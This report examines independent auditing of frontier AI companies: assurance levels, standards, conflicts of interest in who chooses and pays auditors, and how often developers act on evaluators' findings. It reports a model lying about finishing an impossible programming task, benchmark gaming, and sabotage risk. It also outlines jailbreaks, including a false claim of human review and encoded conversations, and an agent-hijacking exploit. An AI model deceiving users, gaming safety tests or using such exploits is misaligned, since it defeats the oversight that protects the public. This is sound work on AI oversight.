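| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures of safeguards |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to important systems, samples of logs, computing records, safety cases and interviews in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
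| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

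At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would miss an ability that only skilled elicitation reveals, and would not discover that a company's safety committee never meets. Some other industries would not call this an audit, but Brundage and colleagues include it because it provides more evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

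An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to check that staff ran them as described, and compares statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that the released model is the one under audit. This could expose a company that reported only its best results, but not one that kept a dangerous model outside the areas the auditor sampled.

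At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless the parties agree otherwise. Auditors follow major decisions as they happen and account for the company's computing power, so a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. The company is not allowed to pay for the audit. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical outsider would not rely on this level when the stakes are very high, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring.

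AAL-4 is meant to deal with that suspicion. Several separately chosen teams would check each other's conclusions, take apart some chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues borrow these ideas from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

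### Has practice moved beyond AAL-1?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was the peak of current practice. One of their first examples was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and it gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the tools needed.

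METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, is a good test of whether practice has caught up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

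METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. API tests alone could hardly have supported either finding.

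The length of the work, the interviews and the computing data fit AAL-2, but the scope is too narrow, because METR was investigating one question and an AAL-2 audit covers a company's practices more broadly. AAL-2 also calls for stronger safeguards on independence, such as waiting periods between jobs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, which rules out AAL-3. The assessment is therefore best classed as AAL-1 for the company as a whole, with evidence close to AAL-2 on its one question.

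Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions make METR's reasoning harder for readers to check, but they don't lower the assurance level, which depends on what the auditor saw. Two audits at the same level can therefore give the public very different amounts of evidence.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and its investigation of the Hugging Face incident also went deeper than API tests, but the report concentrated on rogue deployments and the investigation on a single week. The January judgement is out of date on access but still about right on breadth, though that could change now that a METR team has begun to receive what Anthropic calls "employee-like access". AAL-3 would require much more, including years of continuous work, authority to examine any part of the company and reliable records of all its computing.

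### What the existing standards certify

The assurance levels are a proposal, and no body certifies audits against them. Companies and evaluators can already use several published standards, but none of those below certifies that a frontier model is safe.

| Standard | What it covers | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI risks | How a particular model behaves |
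| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Whether the companies they certify have safe products |
| SOC 2 | A service provider's general controls, such as those on security | Risks specific to AI agents |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | How the developer of the underlying model manages its own risks |
| AEF-1 | The conditions under which an evaluator worked | Whether the tests were any good |

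ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including how competent their auditors must be. A customer who sees a certificate from a body that meets these requirements has better reason to believe that the company's risk management exists and works as described.

In a SOC 2 examination, accountants assess the controls at a company that provides services to others. A software company could pass even if its AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email. AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), is designed for AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, data privacy, accountability and society, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer the two assessments together, and Desai reports that the package includes new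 tests every quarter. KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the SOC 2 criteria to cover AI.

KPMG and the AI companies Harvey and Cursor have each had one of their own agents certified under AIUC-1. This shows that businesses want the certificate, but it doesn't show that certified agents cause less harm. AIUC itself accredits the auditors who apply its standard, whereas separate bodies accredit ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

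AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard from December 2025, covers the evaluator's working conditions rather than a product. For example, the company that provides the system must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their report, as METR has done. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to compare twelve evaluation projects, but found that the standard fitted some imperfectly because it was designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems.

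Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist has large gaps. Its question about employment covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, not someone who left last month or is waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the checklist question was "No" despite the evaluator's job talks. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own list of disclosures, but a less open evaluator could have answered the question truthfully without disclosing them.

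The Frontier Model Forum does not offer a certificate. Its report describes what member companies do, and separates three purposes that an announcement of "third-party assessment" can blur:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for instance by repeating a test on which a model fell just below a dangerous threshold.
- Robustness means testing the developer's safety claims with different methods, which the assessor chooses.
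- Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

An outside biologist who designs a test for a developer supplements the developer's work but does not necessarily check any of its claims. A reader who sees only the words "third-party assessment" could easily assume that the biologist had checked them.

### What a report should disclose

Readers could cope with insistent terms if reports described the work in enough detail. Staufer and colleagues designed the "audit card", a checklist of facts that readers need to interpret an evaluation. They scored how strongly each of 25 papers recommended reporting particular facts, then interviewed ten experts to refine the list. Most of the 21 governance frameworks they compared it with gave little guidance on reporting.

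Evaluators are meant to use the card to justify their choices, state their assumptions, acknowledge the limits of their findings and provide six kinds of context. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account).

| Context | What the report should state | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
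| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | What they evaluated and why, and when the findings will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen, and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |

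Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing about access, and 17 contained nothing about how the auditors were chosen or paid. Most were developers' reports on their own models, for which payment may seem less relevant, but the 17 also included all seven reports from the outside evaluators AISI, METR and Apollo Research.

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report that said nobody had reviewed the work and explained why would get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues also chose the reports themselves, and evaluators have improved since then. For example, METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic discloses who had the right to redact it and includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

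Governments have begun to agree on some of these points. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an international network of government bodies recommends that evaluators state their objectives, explain their methods, report uncertainty and describe each evaluation separately. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that they should specify the contexts to which their results apply. A hospital could then see that a test of a chatbot's medical answers covered only adults. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. In earlier discussions, members and companies had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, because evaluations vary so much.

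### The case for and against early standards

Common standards would make results easier to compare. If one evaluator reports that a chatbot refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests and another reports 95 percent for a competing chatbot, the difference may be due to the evaluators using different requests. The Frontier Model Forum attributes this problem to the lack of technical standards, and AISI expects the network's guidance to reduce it.

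But a standard can also preserve a weak test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to score well without making them safer. If a standard required a good score, a company could meet it with a model that was no safer.

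Even a sound test can become outdated, for instance if a standard fixes a token budget that is too small for newer models. Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a developer might point to a certificate after an accident even though the certifier had never examined the part that failed.

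These objections apply mostly to standardizing the tests, and they are much weaker against standards for disclosure. An evaluator using any method can report which version it tested, what access it had, who funded the work and how much was redacted. This information would also help researchers learn which tests should become standard. Cotra herself wants more of the evidence made public, because she thinks safety standards cannot develop if outsiders have to rely on opaque judgements. NIST, the US standards agency, is similarly cautious in its outline for a standard on AI testing, which offers a general framework and avoids prescribing methods while they are changing so fast.

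Disclosure can become box-ticking too, as the job talks at Anthropic show. The Forum could close that gap by asking about past work and pending offers, but a list of yes-or-no questions will always miss some relationships. A checklist therefore works better with an open question, such as whether anything else could make a reasonable reader doubt the evaluator's impartiality. Financial auditors already have to meet a similar test.

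## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and does it matter?

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor and can replace it the next year, the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. An auditor who fears losing the next contract may interpret ambiguous evidence in the developer's favor, even if the developer never asks for leniency. A developer can also talk to several firms before hiring one and pick the least demanding.

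Credit rating agencies had this conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate securities, including bundles of mortgages. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Agencies gave top ratings to securities that contained risky loans, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

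Frontier developers mostly choose their own evaluators too. After promising in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Legally requiring an audit does not necessarily remove the conflict of interest. An Illinois law quoted by Charnock and colleagues requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit, so developers still hire their own auditors.

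An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a developer. It needs access to the next model and perhaps free computing power, and its staff may hope to work for the developer. There are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one cannot easily find another. METR acknowledged this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and one reader commented on the report that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

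### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on this conflict comes from factories in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year field experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator.

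The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Despite the rules, some auditors had probably not taken the readings they reported.

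The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
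- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these "back-checks" earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. Back-checks showed that 29 percent of reports on whether a pollutant met the limit falsely claimed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

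About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and air pollution showed no clear change. Capping the readings from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

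The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent when the excess was less than half the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

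Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years is also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. About three in ten factories in both groups submitted no audit report in a given year, so better incentives for auditors did not get factories that avoided audits to take part. The regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment and double-checking in 2015, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* and *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, both published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong.

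### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, qualified auditors working under strict rules misreported pollution when the factories they audited chose and paid them. The same firms reported more accurately when someone else chose and paid them. This mechanism is not specific to pollution, but the size of the effect may be, because Gujarat's auditors competed on price and factories could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results.

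Gujarat also had about 40 audit firms. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer in depth, so a random draw would often produce the same one. However, randomness may matter less than preventing the factory from choosing or dismissing its auditor, and an outside body could prevent developers from doing so even if only three evaluators were qualified. The body would probably want to assign evaluators for several years, since they need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

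One possible advantage of a small market is that each auditor has more reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues add that very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not produced reliable reporting without oversight. Enron's auditor, for example, was one of the five largest audit firms.

Back-checks would work for some AI tests. A second team could rerun a sample of jailbreak attempts on the same version of a chatbot and compare the results. A judgement that the risk of sabotage is very low would be harder to check, because two honest teams might disagree. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy has the same problem, since someone has to know the right answer to award it.

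Planted flaws could supply that answer. Duflo and colleagues mention the economist Rahman's theoretical proposal that an overseer secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. An overseer of AI auditors could include a model with a known flaw among those they examine. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to take the readings, but an auditor who missed the flaw in a model might have been lenient or might have lacked the skill to find it, and the overseer would not know which.

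The fall in pollution would be the hardest result to reproduce in AI auditing, because it depended on a regulator that already punished the worst offenders once it had reliable evidence. If nobody can penalize an AI developer, making its auditors more truthful may improve their reports without changing what the developer does.

### Who funds frontier AI evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' system cards. Some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

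The outside evaluators got most of their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this funding was more concentrated than chance would explain. Evaluators therefore face risks unrelated to developers. If one large donor changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose funding at once.

The map shows only what developers chose to mention in their system cards and what evaluators and funders disclosed, so it would miss an outside test that a company commissioned but nobody disclosed. A count of evaluations also doesn't measure effort, since a short benchmark and a long investigation can each count as one. The 68 percent figure therefore describes the published record, not the share of all safety testing that companies do themselves.

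### How evaluators handle their own conflicts

Evaluators disagree about whether taking money from a developer is worse than working for the developer without pay. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. However, it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers and competes with them for staff. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier companies in order to understand those companies' increasingly complex safety arguments.

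Apollo Research generally charges its clients a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. Apollo accepts no fees that depend on the result, and no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on its evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's proposed minimum conditions also cover pay that depends on results and recusal. Such rules stop a developer from paying for a particular result, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

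The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits and studies how to do them, but does not aim to become a commercial auditor. *The Launch of AVERI*, by its co-founder Miles Brundage, lists its funders. They include several current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies, a funding source that METR restricts. Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, is the insurer behind the AIUC-1 standard and would benefit from more demand for audits. No single donor provides most of the money. Five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have offered AVERI free use of their models.

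Conflicts can also come from investments. Epoch AI's *Our funding* states that the research group holds some semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so it gains when the industry does well, whoever pays for a particular project. Epoch also discloses research sponsorship from industry and aims to charge partners at least as much as consultants would.

### Six ways to pay for an audit

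The developer would benefit from a lenient audit no matter who pays for it. The table shows who else might benefit under each payment arrangement.

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who else could gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | An auditor that wants to be hired again |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | An independent fund | Other developers, if a strict precedent would affect them too |
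| The developer, on a regulator's orders | The regulator, or the developer with its approval | A regulator that had overlooked the problem |
| An insurer or business customer | The insurer or customer | Managers who want to sell a policy or start using the product |
| Philanthropists | Usually the evaluator and developer, by agreement | An evaluator that needs continued access, or donors with shares in AI companies |
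| A public body | The government | A government that wants its AI industry to grow |

Kalkar and colleagues, who are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, favour a law that would make developers pay a levy into a fund, with fees that reflect the size and complexity of the work. The fund's administrator would invite qualified evaluators to bid and would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

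Existing institutions provide partial precedents. US listed companies must pay fees to fund the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees that support the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and the agency decides whether to approve them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent review of a financial firm. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays.

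Voluntary funds are easier to start than a compulsory levy but less secure. Meta created an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million for six years, to pay for the Oversight Board that hears appeals about posts on its platforms. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on the company for further funding. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem, but it would need new legislation, and developers could still lobby to keep the fees low. Most of the bodies in the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues do not exist yet or have no authority over AI audits.

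*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues instead for publicly funded institutes to develop tests, on the grounds that reliable measurement of AI benefits everyone. Laws would protect the institutes from the companies they evaluate. The institutes would not need to please a client, but they would also need protection from governments, because a government that has promised voters an AI boom or already bought the model for its own offices may not welcome a damaging report.

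### What would make a developer want a strict audit?

A developer that expects no benefit from a strict audit will prefer a cheap and lenient one. Customers could change this. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports Brundage's view that large businesses may demand audits before they buy AI models. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defence. A hospital that rejects a weak audit gives the developer a reason to pay for a better one. But customers mainly want to know whether the product will work for them, and may not pay to learn whether it could help someone else build a weapon.

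Investors have a broader interest, because any disaster could reduce the value of their shares. Kahn notes that a listed AI company that had not hired auditors might face shareholder lawsuits or action from the Securities and Exchange Commission if a failure lowered its share price. This became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic went public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Audits can also add to a company's legal risk, since their findings could become evidence against it in court.

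Insurers have a more direct reason to want accurate audits, since they pay the claims that result from missed problems. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year and offers a 20 percent discount after a good audit. The discount would save the developer $2 million, which might pay for an audit at the second AI Assurance Level. If the auditor overlooked problems that led to claims, the insurer could stop accepting its reports.

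Insurers do not yet appear to require audits of frontier developers or base prices on them in this way. In January 2026, Brundage told Kahn that insurance was "moving quickly", but described audit requirements as something insurers might introduce. AVERI also hoped to encourage insurance prices that reflect audits. The AIUC-1 standard covers individual AI agents, not the developer of the underlying model.

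Some policies may also exclude harm from AI, which gives the insurer little reason to ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require developers that sell to the public sector to carry explicit AI cover. Even with such cover, insurers would have limited reason to investigate the worst risks. If a policy pays at most $500 million, a catastrophe that causes $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $500 million.

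### Do evaluation organisations help the companies they test?

Some critics think outside evaluators do more harm than good. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes this case against METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. It argues that their work matters only if regulation forces companies to act on dangerous results, and that this work has drawn money and attention away from efforts to pass such regulation. The writer also has a stake in the argument, because the essay recommends that donors support ControlAI instead.

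The essay also accuses evaluators of shifting the burden of proof. It argues that if experts cannot agree on whether a technology might kill everyone, its developers should have to show that it will not. Evaluators instead let development continue unless somebody demonstrates a danger. If they test a model for three weeks and find nothing alarming, the public may feel reassured, even though the AI Security Institute says it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

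One commenter replied that evaluators did not create this burden. In countries such as the United States, companies can generally sell a product until lawmakers restrict it. American drug manufacturers did not have to prove that their products worked until 1962, after decades of weaker laws and a public outcry. Several places, including the European Union and California, have already passed AI laws. Another commenter argued that further laws are easier to pass when evaluators already exist, because lawmakers can simply require companies to work with them.

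METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provides some support for each side. Anthropic bore the burden of arguing that the risk was very low. But METR filled the gaps in that argument partly with its own tests, so some of the proof came from an outsider.

The essay's concerns about independence are confidentiality agreements, developers' control over access, and staff who have worked for the companies. Insiders reportedly told the writer that they could not criticise developers publicly without losing access to models. The insiders are anonymous, but their account fits METR's own account of leaving out some unflattering claims. The evidence about staff is weaker. A former OpenAI employee may be biased but may also know where to look for problems, and one commenter notes that financial regulators recruit from banks for the same reason. METR has also been modest about its role,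 describing its early work with developers as "informal" in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* and stating that it did not yet have formal arrangements for access.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, worries that an evaluator could exaggerate what a model can do while being too lenient about how the developer manages it. Frightening results attract media attention, and developers may welcome them as proof that their models are powerful. Leicht also observes that many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. Opponents can portray this as donors lobbying for work that would go to organisations they support, whether or not the evaluations are sound.

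Leicht suggests separating the two activities. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with no political mission, and government institutes or civil society groups would hire them and decide what to test. Evaluators would then be harder to accuse of campaigning for their own work, but they would depend on those buyers. Leicht acknowledges that philanthropy has so far paid for tests of more distant risks that the commercial market does not cover.

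## Do AI companies act on what outside evaluators find?

Some critics argue that outside evaluations matter only if regulation forces companies to act on them. In the Belfer Center study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler searched the public record for signs that companies act anyway. They tracked 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them, or 86 percent. The share of findings that companies ignored is unknown, because the study relied on the public record.

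### How the study counted findings and responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept the 211 that were adverse, came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

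Because the study used the companies' own frameworks, a company cannot easily dismiss the findings as irrelevant to safety. But the frameworks mostly cover severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so the study's results may not apply to findings about bias or privacy.

The researchers then looked for a response to each finding. A response counted only if the company announced a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. For example, if an evaluator reported a jailbreak that got a chatbot to help with weapons, the response would count if the company wrote that it had retrained its filter because of the report. It would not count if the company retrained the filter without telling anyone, or announced a better filter without mentioning the evaluator. A promise to keep improving safety would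 not count either, because it is not a specific mitigation.

The attribution rule makes sense for the question in the study's title. If a company improves a filter a month after an evaluator criticises it, the company may have already planned the change, and only a statement from the company can show that the criticism prompted it. The rule is too strict for measuring how often companies fix faults, since a fix protects users whether or not the evaluator gets credit.

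The study also looked for effects on policy. It found documented uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### What a missing response could mean

A company may have ignored a finding, disagreed that it called for a fix, replaced the model before fixing the fault, or fixed the fault without saying so. It has reasons to keep quiet, because describing the fix could help attackers and admitting the fault could create evidence for use in court.

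Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI included these figures in its account of Apollo's tests but described no fix. Apollo did not find evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than the models it was compared with, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the result required a new safeguard before release. Other findings call for a different remedy, such as correcting Anthropic's risk report after METR found an error in it.

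Companies said publicly that they acted on 25 of the 179 findings, or 14 percent. The other 154 have no documented response, so the share acted on could be anywhere from 14 percent, if companies did nothing about those findings, to 100 percent, if they acted on all of them. If they privately acted on half of the 154, the share would be 57 percent. The 14 percent figure relies on companies' own accounts, so it does not establish that those faults are gone.

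The sample also leaves out faults that evaluators reported privately and never published. Companies may have fixed many of these, so leaving them out would make companies look less responsive than they are. Also missing are any findings that companies kept from the public, as the exit clauses that Charnock and colleagues discuss would allow, and this would make companies look more responsive than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The reports contained about 2.5 findings each on average, so the 86 percent is not a share of evaluations or of companies.

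The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that frontier developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. The data support this conclusion. The shortage of public evidence matters even if companies fix most faults privately, because a hospital choosing a chatbot cannot take account of a repair it cannot know about.

Repeating the original tests on the models that companies offer now would help separate the explanations. If a fault is still there, the company either did nothing or tried a fix that failed. If the fault is gone, researchers would need the company's internal records to learn whether staff fixed it because of the report or a newer model happened to lack it. Researchers could also compare how often reported faults disappear with how often similar faults disappear at developers that no evaluator had contacted.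 If the rates are the same, the reports probably made little difference. Evaluators could help by stating in each report when they told the company about the fault and what it replied.

### Fixes that companies have documented

Companies have described several cases in which they changed their safeguards after tests by AISI or its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

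| System and finding | Was the fix made before release? | Who reported the fix? | Did the evaluator retest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, 2025: more than a dozen vulnerability reports from AISI | Testing began before release and continued through it | OpenAI | Yes, in repeated rounds, but with no published result for each fix |
| Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025: several kinds of jailbreak found by AISI and CAISI | Testers found some flaws before release and others after | Anthropic | They tested several versions, but with no published result for each fix |
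| ChatGPT Agent, 2025: two security flaws found by CAISI | No, CAISI was testing the released product | OpenAI | OpenAI mentions no retest |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026: a universal jailbreak found by AISI | Yes, according to OpenAI | OpenAI | AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026: universal jailbreaks found by AISI | Yes, for the specific jailbreaks reported | OpenAI | Yes, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round |

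OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of repeated testing. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. In some cases, AISI had found ways to get harmful content into or out of the product without triggering the filters, and OpenAI changed the product's settings. In others, OpenAI retrained the filters or changed how it enforced its rules. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned.

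According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute (AISI) thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI has published little about these fixes itself. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts for details and gives no test results.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company acted on attacks found by outside testers. In one attack, the testers falsely stated that a person had already reviewed the content, and the filter let it through. Anthropic patched this weakness. Another attack encoded a harmful conversation so that the filters did not recognise it. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than blocking only that code. If the account is accurate, this is good evidence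 that an outside finding can change a system's design.

OpenAI says it fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. CAISI had first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections would block them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in.

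OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day in September 2025, and each chose which successes to describe. The accounts are good evidence that outside tests sometimes lead to fixes, but they can't show how often. They are consistent with the Belfer Center study, which found qualifying responses to 25 findings.

### When a fix goes unverified

AISI's experts took six hours to develop the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. OpenAI then made "several updates" to its safeguards, but AISI could not test whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reports that AISI could not confirm the fix.

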